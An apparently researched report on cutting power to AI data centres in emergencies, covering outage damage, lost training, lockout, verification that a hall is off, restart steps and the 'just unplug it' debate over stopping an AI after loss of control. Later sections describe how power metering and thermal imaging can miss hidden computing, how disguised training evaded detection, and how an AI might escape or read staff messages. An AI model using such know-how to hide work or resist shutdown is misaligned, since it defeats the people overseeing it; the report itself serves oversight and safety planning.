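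A 2019 outage in Northern Virginia left more equipment out of action. The Register's *AWS celebrates Labor Day weekend by roasting customer data in US-East-1 BBQ* (2019) quotes AWS's notices to customers. One of ten data centres in a zone lost its grid supply, and its generators began to fail about an hour and a half later, stopping 7.5% of the zone's virtual servers and storage volumes. Nearly five hours after the power returned, 0.5% of the virtual servers were still impaired. If that is a share of the whole zone, as in an earlier notice, about one in 15 of the servers that stopped was still impaired.

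AWS told some customers that their data was unrecoverable, though "impaired" doesn't necessarily mean broken. One customer lost more than a terabyte and had to restore it from a copy about eight hours old.

A cut can also corrupt data on a drive that still works. If the power fails while a computer is saving a file, part of the file may be new and part old. After an outage in Virginia in June 2012, AWS (2012) brought back storage volumes that might have been corrupted this way with reading and writing paused, so customers could check them first. More than six hours after every rack had power again, AWS had returned 90% of the backlog of volumes.

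AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, which have no moving parts. Many data-centre models also contain capacitors that hold enough charge for the drive to finish saving data after a power cut. The AWS figures may therefore overstate the risk to drives inside an AI rack, but they are a reasonable warning for shared storage that still uses hard drives.

### Power supplies, solder and breakers

A power supply that has run for years may fail when it restarts, because its ageing capacitors draw a large current as they recharge. Old fans may not start again either. Staff should expect a few such failures when any long-running hall restarts, even after an orderly shutdown.

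Rapid cooling is a more common fear than the evidence justifies. In the earlier example, a processor ran at 75 °C on 45 °C coolant. After a cut it would cool to the coolant's temperature within seconds, and later to room temperature. The chip, the solder and the circuit board shrink by different amounts, which strains the joints. Engineers often estimate the wear with the Coffin-Manson relation:

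cycles to failure = constant ÷ (temperature change)ⁿ

For solder, the exponent n is roughly 2. A processor that cools by 50 °C, to a room temperature of 25 °C, puts about (50 ÷ 30)², or 2.8, times as much wear on its solder joints as one that cools by 30 °C. A processor can cool by almost 30 °C whenever a job stops, so one emergency cut wears the joints about as much as three ordinary pauses. The formula leaves out the speed of cooling, which can also matter, but the processor cools just as quickly when a job stops normally.

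Ordinary AI work already strains the equipment around the chips. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that training runs can make hundreds of thousands of processors raise and lower their power together within milliseconds, which wears out batteries, generators and cooling systems early. The wear from one more sudden drop in power is therefore a weak reason to delay an emergency cut.

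Manufacturers typically rate large breakers for hundreds of openings at full rated current, so opening one in an emergency uses up only a little of its life. Unsafe switching that can cause an arc flash is more likely to do serious damage.

None of these outage reports gives a failure rate for liquid-cooled AI racks, and applying AWS's figures to them would be a guess. The owner can get a better number by counting failures after the full EPO test and each planned shutdown. Even a low rate matters in a large hall. *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (El-Sayed and Schroeder, 2013) warns that the number of components in a supercomputer drives up its failure rate even when each part is reliable. If one chip in 1,000 failed after a cut, the model hall would lose about 29 of its 28,800 chips.

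A count of the damage from a sudden cut should exclude equipment that overheated before the power went off. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* describes a 2023 outage in which a voltage dip stopped the chillers for two data halls. Staff shut down servers, which let the cooling recover, but Microsoft said the heat had already damaged some storage hardware. Technicians had to remove parts and refit them one at a time to find the faulty ones. Shutting down earlier might have saved some of that equipment.

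### British Airways and the return of power

The best-known claim of serious damage concerns the return of power. British Airways lost power at its main data centre on 27 May 2017, and the failure of its computer systems led it to cancel more than 500 flights. The airline said in a statement reported by Fortune (2017) that the power had returned "in an uncontrolled way" and physically damaged its servers.

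Willie Walsh, chief executive of British Airways' parent company, IAG, blamed the airline's IT outage on an engineer who had disconnected and then reconnected the power supply, according to Computer Weekly's *British Airways IT glitch caused by human error, says IAG CEO*. IT Pro's *A power surge caused British Airways' IT outage* (2017) adds that Walsh said the engineer had switched it off by mistake. IAG commissioned an independent investigation.

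Reconnecting a whole data centre at once can cause damage in at least two ways. Thousands of power supplies draw a charging current at the same moment, which can overload the equipment feeding them, and a badly controlled source can deliver too high a voltage. The airline has not publicly shown which, if either, happened.

BTW Media compared British Airways' statements with the other public evidence and found no published independent report, inventory of damaged equipment or record of the breakers. Local electricity companies reportedly saw no surge on their networks, which doesn't contradict the airline's account because a surge could have started inside the building. But the company that managed the site disputed reports that anyone had established the cause. British Airways later sued its data-centre supplier, according to IT Pro's *British Airways sues data centre supplier for 2017 outage*,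 so it had a financial interest in who was at fault.

The airline recorded £56 million in extra compensation and baggage claims, but that was the cost of disrupted travel and is little evidence of hardware damage. Good evidence supports a power failure as the start of the outage, but the only evidence of damage is the company's own account. Even if that account is right, the case is a reason to reconnect equipment carefully, not evidence that switching servers off damages them.

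### Fifteen minutes of lost training

A training job that loses power also loses whatever it has done since its last checkpoint. If the cut can come at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints:

lost work = number of chips × checkpoint interval ÷ 2

With 28,800 chips and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the model hall loses an average of 7,200 chip-hours of work in a sudden cut (28,800 × 0.5 ÷ 2), and nearly 14,400 at worst. Saving every five minutes would reduce the average to 1,200, but each save can slow the job. If the power fails during a save, that checkpoint may be unusable, so the operator should also keep the previous one, preferably in another building.

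The price of a chip-hour varies with the contract, so the figures below assume $3. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts the capital cost of a large AI site in Georgia at $24.1 billion for 636 MW of computing power, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, the model hall would cost about $1.8 billion, or $63,000 per chip. Over four years of constant use, that is $1.80 per chip-hour before electricity, staff and profit. Replacing a single chip should cost less than $63,000 because the building and cooling already exist, so the table assumes $40,000.

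| Loss | Amount | Cost under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training since the last checkpoint | 7,200 chip-hours | $21,600 |
| Four hours offline | 115,200 chip-hours | $345,600 |
| A day offline | 691,200 chip-hours | $2.1 million |
| Replacing 1% of the chips | 288 chips | $11.5 million |

A day offline costs 96 times as much as the 15 minutes of lost training, whatever the hourly price. Replacing even one chip also costs more than the lost training. The 1% figure is an assumption chosen for convenience, and the operator can adjust it after measuring its own failures.

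In allAfrica's *Zimbabwe*, a version of the report on power swings, Jason Hoffman of the data-centre company Switch says the biggest financial consequence of a breakdown is the revenue lost while computers sit idle, which exceeds the cost of a new pump or breaker.

A job that spans several halls can lose more because, with ordinary recovery, cutting power to one hall sends the entire job back to its last checkpoint. For a job the size of Meta's test on 98,000 processors, losing 15 minutes of work wastes 24,500 chip-hours, or about $74,000.

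The hall may stay offline much longer than the cut itself. In the three AWS outages, restoring power was only the start of the recovery:

| Outage | Time without power | Recovery, counted from the loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2012 | Up to 20 minutes | Most virtual servers after 3 to 4 hours |
| Sydney, 2016 | 81 minutes | Over 80% after about 2½ hours, nearly all after 9½ hours |
| Virginia, 2019 | Under 2 hours | All but 1% after nearly 5 hours |

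A bottleneck in the process for starting servers slowed the recovery in 2012, and a software bug that nobody had noticed slowed the one in 2016. An AI operator can look for such problems by restarting a whole zone during planned maintenance.

The safety team can also act on less certainty when a false alarm costs less. If a mistaken shutdown would cost the operator $2 million, a shutdown to prevent $100 million in damage, the threshold in the proposed US law, is worth ordering whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2%. This calculation leaves out deaths, as well as losses to other users of the hall.

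An abrupt cut can also leave tasks half done in systems outside the hall. An AI agent may have placed an order without paying for it, or changed half the records in a customer's database. Restarting the agent from a checkpoint won't undo those actions, and the agent may repeat them. Someone has to check the agent's records against the outside systems before it resumes.

### The Pangyo fire

On 15 October 2022, a fire at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, disrupted messaging, payments and taxis across South Korea. The data centre belonged to the technology company SK C&C. Kakao and Naver, the country's two leading internet companies, both had servers there, as did several SK companies.

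The fire began in a lithium-ion battery room on the third basement floor, according to government findings reported by Choi and Cha in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*. The battery monitoring system showed normal temperatures until just before the fire. A gas extinguishing system activated, but gas has limited effect on burning lithium-ion batteries.

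The science ministry put the start of the fire at about 15:19 and the loss of service power at about 15:22, Lim reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident"*. The Asia Business Daily's *Spark from One Battery in Electrical Room* reports that police put the start of the fire at 15:33. Kakao's users began having trouble at about 15:30, which fits the ministry's times better.

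Accounts also differ on why the power went off. The government found that heat had probably stopped some of the UPS units and that the batteries were not fully separated from the UPS equipment. It also said someone cut the power to prevent water from the hoses from causing electrical leakage. EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents, attributes the cut to the fire department. A Kakao official told reporters that the company had started copying data elsewhere after the fire broke out, but that the unexpected shutdown interrupted the copying.

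These accounts are consistent if the fire cut off part of the power supply at 15:22 and people switched off the rest later, before spraying water. None of them gives a time for a second cut, so 15:22 may be when service power first failed rather than when the whole building was safe to spray.

DatacenterDynamics reports that 43 to 47 million of South Korea's 51 million people used KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app. Most of Kakao's other services required a KakaoTalk login, so one failure also disrupted payments, taxi bookings, games, music and the Daum web portal. *Boss of Korea’s biggest social media service resigns after massive outage* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2022) describes people who couldn't hail a taxi, or who found one but couldn't pay for the ride. Others couldn't buy groceries or reach relatives abroad.

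Firefighters put out the fire at 23:45, and nobody was hurt. KakaoTalk could send and receive some messages again after about 11 hours, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Incident, Main Cause 'Battery'... Government Discusses Measures with IDC Operators*. The building's power supply reached 95% on 18 October and 100% at about 05:00 on 19 October, as Lee reported in *SK C&C "Pangyo Data Center Power Supply Completed"*. Full power returned more than 85 hours after service power had gone off. Kakao had about 32,000 servers there and needed another 42 hours, until about 23:00 on 20 October, to restore all its services.

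The site then ran without backup power. DatacenterDynamics' *Police raid SK Group over Kakao fire outage* warned that this could cause further disruption over the following three weeks.

Naver was in the same building but restored most of its main services within 20 minutes to 12 hours. It had its own data centre elsewhere and kept working copies of its services at more than one site. Kakao Bank avoided the outage because it used a different company's building.

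Kakao had copied much of its data, but it had no second site for some of the tools that engineers needed to restart its services. Lee (2022) describes an inquiry for the company, which found that Kakao had duplicated some systems only within the Pangyo building. Kakao also had too few spare computers elsewhere to replace the site. Its staff could not coordinate as usual because KakaoTalk and the company's workplace app were both down.

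The outage led to 105,116 damage claims, and one of Kakao's two chief executives resigned. The other said the company had not prepared for the shutdown of an entire data centre. The government asked SK C&C to give each zone its own power cut-off, which staff could operate without entering the affected area, and to practise using these controls. With them, firefighters might have needed to cut power to fewer tenants, although the damaged UPS units would still have stopped some servers.

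### How far the outage spreads

When a breaker opens, everything fed through it stops unless it has another supply, so the electrical layout determines the smallest possible outage. In the New York subway case, pressing one distribution unit's button stranded 80 trains. An operator who wants to keep a customer's service running has to put that customer's equipment on a separate feed before the emergency.

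A fire can extend the outage to equipment that is electrically separate. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving batteries away from the computers to a safer room. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), reports that the fire burned out one computer room and that all 709 government systems in the centre stopped.

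Staff restored 693 of the affected systems at Daejeon by 14 November and moved the rest to another city, finishing 95 days after the fire. Recovery from a clean power cut would normally be quicker, because the fire also destroyed equipment. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that auditors blamed unlicensed subcontractors who worked without safety measures, and that the centre had earlier refused a fire safety inspection.

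Control systems can spread an outage to buildings that still have power. The 2012 Virginia outage affected one data centre with less than 10% of the region's computing resources, but that building held the main copy of the database AWS used to manage the region. The other copies switched to read-only mode, and for 66 minutes customers couldn't start new virtual servers anywhere in the region, even to replace the ones they had lost. Kakao's missing management tools caused a similar problem.

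Backup copies help only if the same cut doesn't take them offline too. In the 2023 Azure outage, so many storage servers went down that every copy of some customers' data was offline. Two large customers, Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, lost service completely.

After the fire department cut power to the AWS site in the Emirates in March 2026, a second of the region's three Availability Zones was also impaired. CRN reports that customers saw high failure rates when storing or retrieving data. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app went down around the same time, but it is not confirmed that the power cut caused the outage. According to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026), the bank blamed a wider regional IT disruption and didn't name AWS.

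Before switching off a zone, an incident lead therefore needs to know whether anything outside it depends on its login system, storage or management tools. The site can keep a list of these dependencies with the breaker list, and check it by disconnecting the zone's network for a few minutes during maintenance. Any outside service that fails during the test belongs on the list.

### Hospitals and emergency services

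Critical users may depend on the AI itself, even if they have no equipment in the building. A hospital that uses an AI service to write up notes can go back to typing, but an emergency dispatcher who relies on one to translate calls may have no interpreter available when it stops.

The AI developer may not know which customers depend on its model. A hospital, for example, might buy software from a company that rents access to the model from a cloud provider, so two companies stand between the person ordering the shutdown and the people who depend on the service. Contracts can require each company to report safety-critical uses and provide an emergency telephone number. The hospital should also test its fallback by working without the service for an hour.

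Moving these customers to another site works well in a fire, but after a loss of control that site may have to shut down too. In that case, the fallback should be a different model, or an older version that the safety team has no reason to distrust, and it should use separate credentials. It may perform worse, but a dispatcher needs basic translation more than the newest features.

A short telephone warning can help critical users, such as hospitals, if it doesn't delay a rescue. Someone can make the calls while the safety team is still deciding whether to order the cut. If the emergency is a loss of control over an AI system, the caller should avoid the company's chat and email, in case the system can read them. If nobody can contact a hospital and the danger is severe, the incident lead, not the technician at the breaker, should weigh the harm of cutting the hospital's service against the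 harm of waiting.

### Separate buildings for AI

Many of these outages would affect fewer people if AI computing had its own buildings. Staff could then cut the power without also stopping a bank's payment system or an airline's bookings. They would probably hesitate less because a false alarm would mainly disrupt the AI operator and its customers.

Separating AI work from other customers' services also makes commercial sense, because much AI work can tolerate interruptions that a bank can't. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company left out on-site generation, UPS systems and dual power feeds for the AI processors at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. It relies on a dependable grid connection and expects 99.99% availability, about 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9%.

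A building with no generators or UPS backing up its processors should be easier to shut down, because opening the grid breaker should stop the processors almost at once. Staff would still have to check for batteries in the racks and for other equipment, such as storage, that might have its own backup.

Housing AI racks in a separate building has drawbacks. An AI service also needs ordinary servers for logins, billing and customer data. Putting them in another building adds network delay and another connection that can fail, but if they stay beside the AI racks, an emergency shutdown could cut their power too. Small AI companies may rent only a few racks and can't fill a building. Shutting down a large campus devoted to AI also removes more load from the grid at once.

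Unused space is probably the easiest cost to estimate. If separating AI from other work leaves 10% of the model hall's 48 MW empty, and the building, power and cooling cost $10 million per megawatt, the empty 4.8 MW would cost $48 million. That is less than 3% of the $1.8 billion that the fully equipped hall would cost, based on Epoch AI's figures. The premium is modest for a company building a new campus, but a landlord with an existing mixed building would find it much harder to justify moving the tenants out.

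The case for a separate building is strong for the largest training runs and for agents that act with little supervision, because these are the jobs someone is most likely to need to stop quickly. They also fill enough racks to use the space. Ordinary AI services with many small customers gain less from a separate building, because the people who depend on them lose service in a shutdown wherever the racks are.

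Existing halls can get much of the benefit by keeping the riskiest jobs in one electrical zone, away from other customers, as suggested earlier. In the model hall, login systems and management tools for the other three zones would also have to move out of that zone, along with any shared network equipment. Otherwise the racks in those three zones would keep their power but might still stop working for their customers. Even with zoning, a serious fire could force the fire service to shut off the whole building.

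## Confirming that the hall is off, keeping it off and restoring power

A drop in a site's metered grid power is weak evidence that its computers have stopped, because they may be running on backup power. In July 2026, for example, 3,800 MW of data-centre load in Virginia moved from the grid to backup power. The customers moved it back within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, included in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

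### What a fall of 40 MW means

Suppose staff cut the power to the model hall but leave its cooling on, and the reading on the campus's grid meter falls by 40 MW. The racks draw 48 MW at full load, so the drop is 8 MW less than expected, the equivalent of 67 racks. This difference doesn't prove that those racks are running on generators, because the hall may have been drawing less than its full load before the cut.

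Racks moving to the site's generators would not explain the 8 MW gap between the hall's expected 48 MW load and the 40 MW fall at the grid meter. Generator power doesn't pass through that meter, so those racks would be part of the fall. The hall may have been drawing less than 48 MW beforehand, some of its racks may still be drawing from the grid, or the other nine halls may have increased their load. Those halls' racks draw 432 MW, so a 2% rise would be enough.

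Every case in this table produces the same 40 MW fall:

| What happened | Generators supply to the hall | Racks still draw |
|---|---|---|
| The hall was drawing 40 MW and all of it stopped | 0 | 0 |
| It was drawing 48 MW, all of it stopped, and other halls drew 8 MW more | 0 | 0 |
| It was drawing 48 MW and staff missed feeds carrying 8 MW | 0 | 8 MW |
| It was drawing 48 MW, of which 30 MW stopped and 10 MW moved to generators | 10 MW | 18 MW |
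| It was drawing 40 MW and all of it moved to generators | 40 MW | 40 MW |

In the last case the whole hall is still computing, and a transfer to backup power of that size would not be unusual. When data-centre load moved to backup power in Virginia in July 2024, about 60 load points each dropped by between 2 and 85 MW (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*).

To find out which case applies, staff need to know the hall's load just before the cut and then take readings from the busways, which carry power to the racks whatever its source. Those readings don't include rack batteries, so someone has to check the batteries at the racks.

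The campus meter is also too coarse to detect a few racks that are still running. If it is accurate to 0.5%, its error at 550 MW can be up to 2.75 MW, which is the power drawn by 23 racks.

### Testing for voltage

A meter that shows no current can tell the safety team that a busway is no longer powering any computers. It can't tell a medic that the busway is safe to touch, because a conductor can be live without carrying current. To establish that equipment is de-energised, electricians test for voltage. The usual US practice, which the NFPA sets out in its workplace standard NFPA 70E, goes roughly as follows:

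1. List every source that could feed the equipment, using up-to-date drawings. In an AI hall the list includes the rack batteries and any DC link from a separate power rack.
2. Open the disconnecting device for each source. Where the contacts are visible, check that they have separated, because a handle can move while a damaged contact stays closed.
3. Lock and label each device.
4. Wait for capacitors to discharge, or discharge them with the proper tool.
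5. Try the voltage tester on a known live source, test every conductor against the others and against earth, then try the tester on the live source again. The second check shows that it didn't fail partway through.
6. Connect the conductors to earth temporarily if stored charge or another source could make them live again.

The voltage tester has to suit the equipment. A tester set to AC may read close to zero on a charged DC bus bar, including the 800-volt bars manufacturers are introducing.

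Electricians also have to test for backfeed, which is power flowing from the site towards a supply that should be dead. Dominion reported in its preliminary findings that one data centre fed current back into the faulted transmission line during the July 2026 event. An open utility breaker therefore doesn't make the cable between the utility and the site safe.

Testing a whole hall takes far longer than stopping it. A three-phase busway needs at least six readings, three between phases and three to earth. The model hall's 32 busways therefore need at least 192 readings, which take about 32 minutes at ten seconds per reading. Checking the DC bus bar in each of the 400 racks, at 30 seconds a rack, adds 3 hours 20 minutes. In a rescue, electricians should test only the equipment within reach of the casualty and the rescuers. In a loss of control, the safety team can act on the current readings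 and leave the full test for later.

### Locking the breakers open

In an ordinary lockout, each worker puts a personal padlock on the open breaker and keeps the key. If several people are working, a hasp holds all their locks, and the breaker can't close until the last one comes off. US workplace rules generally require the person who fitted a lock to remove it.

This system protects people working on the equipment, so the locks come off when the work is finished, which could be far too early after a loss of control. The incident lead should add separate locks and give the keys to someone who has no stake in restarting the job. The model hall needs 32 of these locks if staff apply them at the switchboards, or fewer if it has a suitable isolator further upstream.

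Many large breakers have motors that let an operator close them remotely, so staff should physically block the mechanism with a padlock and disconnect the motor's control supply. On some switchgear, they can also withdraw the breaker from its connections, which leaves a visible gap. Changing a setting in the building management system is not a lockout, because anyone who controls that system can change it back.

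### What an outside inspector can check

A regulator, or another country that has signed an agreement on AI, may not want to take the owner's word that a hall is off. Researchers who study such agreements have considered several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Utility metering | A large change in power from the grid | Generators, batteries and a few racks on a big campus |
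| Thermal images from outside | Hot generator exhausts and working cooling equipment | Small loads inside a large building |
| Cameras | Someone touching a breaker, a lock or a rack | Voltage, and any room without a camera |
| Visits | Voltage tests, locks and a count of the racks | Hidden equipment, and changes after the inspector leaves |

A hall that has been shut down can also look active in thermal images. If 1,000 tonnes of warm cooling water loses 5°C after a shutdown, it gives off 5.8 MWh of heat, enough to release 5 MW for more than an hour. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres larger than about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but finding a building doesn't show that its computers are off. A thermal image taken inside the hall is more useful, because a rack that is still much warmer than its neighbours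 half an hour after the power is cut is probably still running.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats power, heat and network readings as "some clues", but relies on a combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and in-person inspectors for reasonable assurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting buildings during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared computers. An inspector could also trace the power feeds before the walls are closed up, which would help with an emergency cut.

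Cameras and visits are already available. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research. However, the owner or its government has to let the inspectors in.

### How much computing a power reading can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing could take place without contradicting a trusted power meter. The energy reading sets this limit:

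largest hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work

Energy use here is per operation, and overhead means everything except computing, such as cooling. Hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI processor, could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This upper bound can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, lowered the upper bound to 0.059 times that capacity.

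A claim that a hall is off is much easier to check. The declared work is zero, so the first part of the formula disappears and hidden computing could only use power declared as overhead. If an inspector accepts 1 MW for pumps, lights and battery charging, that power could run eight racks instead. Measuring the rack feeds separately solves this, because they should read zero.

Fast metering could also reveal that someone has restarted a training job, because the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm during training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test a method that tracks this rhythm. With at least two readings a second and a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method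 still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. A billing meter that records one total every 15 minutes would be too slow. The method also needs a trial at a real site, where many unrelated jobs may share the meter.

If a hall has to stay off for weeks, an inspector could attend the voltage tests, put numbered seals on the locked breakers, and leave a camera and a voltage recorder on the busways. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this kind of continuous check for hardware whose use inspectors can't otherwise verify.

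### What can turn the hall back on

Electrical equipment often tries to restore power automatically. When the Virginia line failed in July 2026, automatic controls at both ends tried repeatedly over 81 seconds to re-energise it, then locked it out. Disconnecting the power deliberately shouldn't normally trigger such attempts, but staff should ask the utility to confirm that it has blocked them.

An on-site automatic transfer switch moves the load to a generator when the grid supply fails and usually moves it back when the supply returns. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, battery-based UPS units also return the load to the grid once its voltage is normal, while rotary units typically need someone to transfer it by hand. Neither a transfer switch nor a UPS can restore power to the racks through a breaker that is locked open.

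Many servers have a setting that determines whether they stay off, turn on or go back to their previous state when power returns. "Stay off" is the safest choice for a hall that may need an emergency cut. Staff should select it in advance, because they can't change the setting while the server has no power.

The scheduling software usually runs on ordinary servers outside the AI racks. It may keep a stopped job in its queue and restart it when enough machines become available, or restart it immediately in another hall. Staff therefore need to suspend the job everywhere as soon as they cut the power. If they can't trust the scheduler, they should disconnect it and later rebuild it from a clean copy.

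### Before the power returns

After a fire or leak, the main question is whether the equipment is dry, undamaged and safe to energise. After a loss of control, operators must also deal with the AI system before restoring power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a system from neutralising the threat it poses, and warns that lifting containment too early brings back the original situation.

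Before re-energising the model hall, staff should:

- unplug the hall's outside network connections, so that a server that starts unexpectedly can't receive work or reach other systems;
- cancel the suspended job in every scheduler that could restart it;
- revoke the passwords and access keys that the AI system used;
- preserve copies of the logs and weights for investigators, on equipment that can't run the model;
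- block automatic restart in the transfer switches and UPS units.

Removing all the drives would take too long to be a general precaution. With 18 compute trays per rack and four data drives per tray, the hall has 28,800 data drives. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 160 hours to remove them. Keeping the room locked and the racks without power is more practical until investigators know which drives matter.

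Gruetzemacher suggests that computers restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay in it until people have verified that the threat is gone. He thinks AI data centres may need a safe mode designed for loss-of-control incidents. In the model hall, this could mean starting a few servers from a trusted system image, with no network connection and none of the old jobs running.

### Bringing back cooling and power

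Cooling comes first, because coolant has to be flowing before any server starts. The schedule below is an illustration with assumed times, for a hall whose equipment is undamaged:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Start the pumps and check for leaks, flow and temperature |
| 0:30 | Energise the UPS units with all 32 switchboard breakers open |
| 0:45 | Close the two breakers for the first 25 racks, with the servers off |
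| 0:50 to 2:00 | Add another 25 racks every five minutes |
| 2:05 | Start storage and management servers on an isolated network |
| 2:35 | Start AI servers in small groups, in safe mode |

Restoring power to 25 racks at a time spreads out the charging current of the power supplies. Transformers also draw a brief surge, sometimes around ten times their normal current, when staff first energise them. If something fails, working in groups confines the fault to those 25 racks and makes it easier to find.

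The rack batteries also need power to recharge. If they have discharged all 3.2 MWh, recharging them over four hours takes at least 0.8 MW, about as much as seven racks draw at full load. Staff should expect this power draw and not mistake it for computing.

Restart times have varied widely. Every system at New York's subway control centre was working 45 minutes after staff reset the breakers, while the Pangyo building took more than three days to regain full power.

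The utility supplying a large campus also has to prepare for the returning load. NERC advises grid operators to include a maximum rate of reconnection in their agreements with large customers. If each model hall needs 80 minutes to add its 48 MW in five-minute steps, restarting all ten in sequence takes 13 hours 20 minutes. Restarting them together would be quicker but add 30 MW at each step.

Several people should be able to refuse a restart. The electrical lead confirms that the equipment is safe, and everyone who put a lock on a breaker has to remove their own. After a fire, the incident commander releases the building. AWS could restore power in the Emirates only after the fire department had done this. For a campus, the utility also agrees to the timing. After a loss of control, a safety lead who isn't responsible for the stopped job decides whether that job may run again. Other tenants'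 racks can be switched on earlier if investigators are satisfied that the AI system had no access to them.

### The "just unplug it" argument

People often suggest unplugging a dangerous AI system. Cutting the power does stop the system on the computers in one hall, because no software, however capable, can run on a processor without power.

Some researchers extend this to AI systems as a whole, provided the systems stay inside known data centres. Barnett and colleagues state this condition when they call shutdown relatively straightforward. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that complete shutdown remains reliable even when other checks leave doubts, as long as every AI chip is in a controlled facility. They say the operator could then cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. Many existing sites have no such point, but an owner could build one.

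A service and its stored weights are often spread over several sites, and people then have to find every copy before they can switch the service off. Barnett and colleagues think tracking down a system that has escaped could be very difficult or effectively impossible. They rate data-centre inspections as ready to use, but say chips that can report their own location don't yet have even working prototypes.

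Nobody has a full list of advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million and estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. The model hall contains 28,800 chips, so even 300,000 would fill ten such halls.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching off hardware is often a practical safeguard, but point out that it works only if people notice the danger in time and can stop the system without causing something worse.

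Opposition to a shutdown can delay the order to open the breakers, though it doesn't make them less effective. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a discussion at the British foreign ministry, considers who "we" refers to. People whose income or essential services depend on an AI system have reason to oppose a shutdown, and those in charge may disagree about whether the danger justifies it.

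A power cut can't reverse what an AI system has already done. Payments may have gone through, people may have acted on its advice, and software it wrote may be running on other companies' computers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping the source can prevent further damage but leaves earlier consequences in place.

These objections are strongest against the idea that one switch can stop any AI system at any time. They are much weaker for a new model that is still in training and whose weights have never left a few known halls, because cutting power to those halls stops every running copy, and securing the drives and backups prevents a restart. The objections carry more weight for a service that already runs in several regions.

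If a system has spread beyond data centres, the remaining options are far more destructive. Gruetzemacher puts disrupting a single data centre in the lowest of his three classes of response. The highest includes shutting down power infrastructure, which he expects could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the grid only as a subject for further research. Cutting power to one hall on a false alarm might cost its operator a few million dollars. That is far less than the harm a grid shutdown could do, which is a good reason to act while people can still unplug the system.
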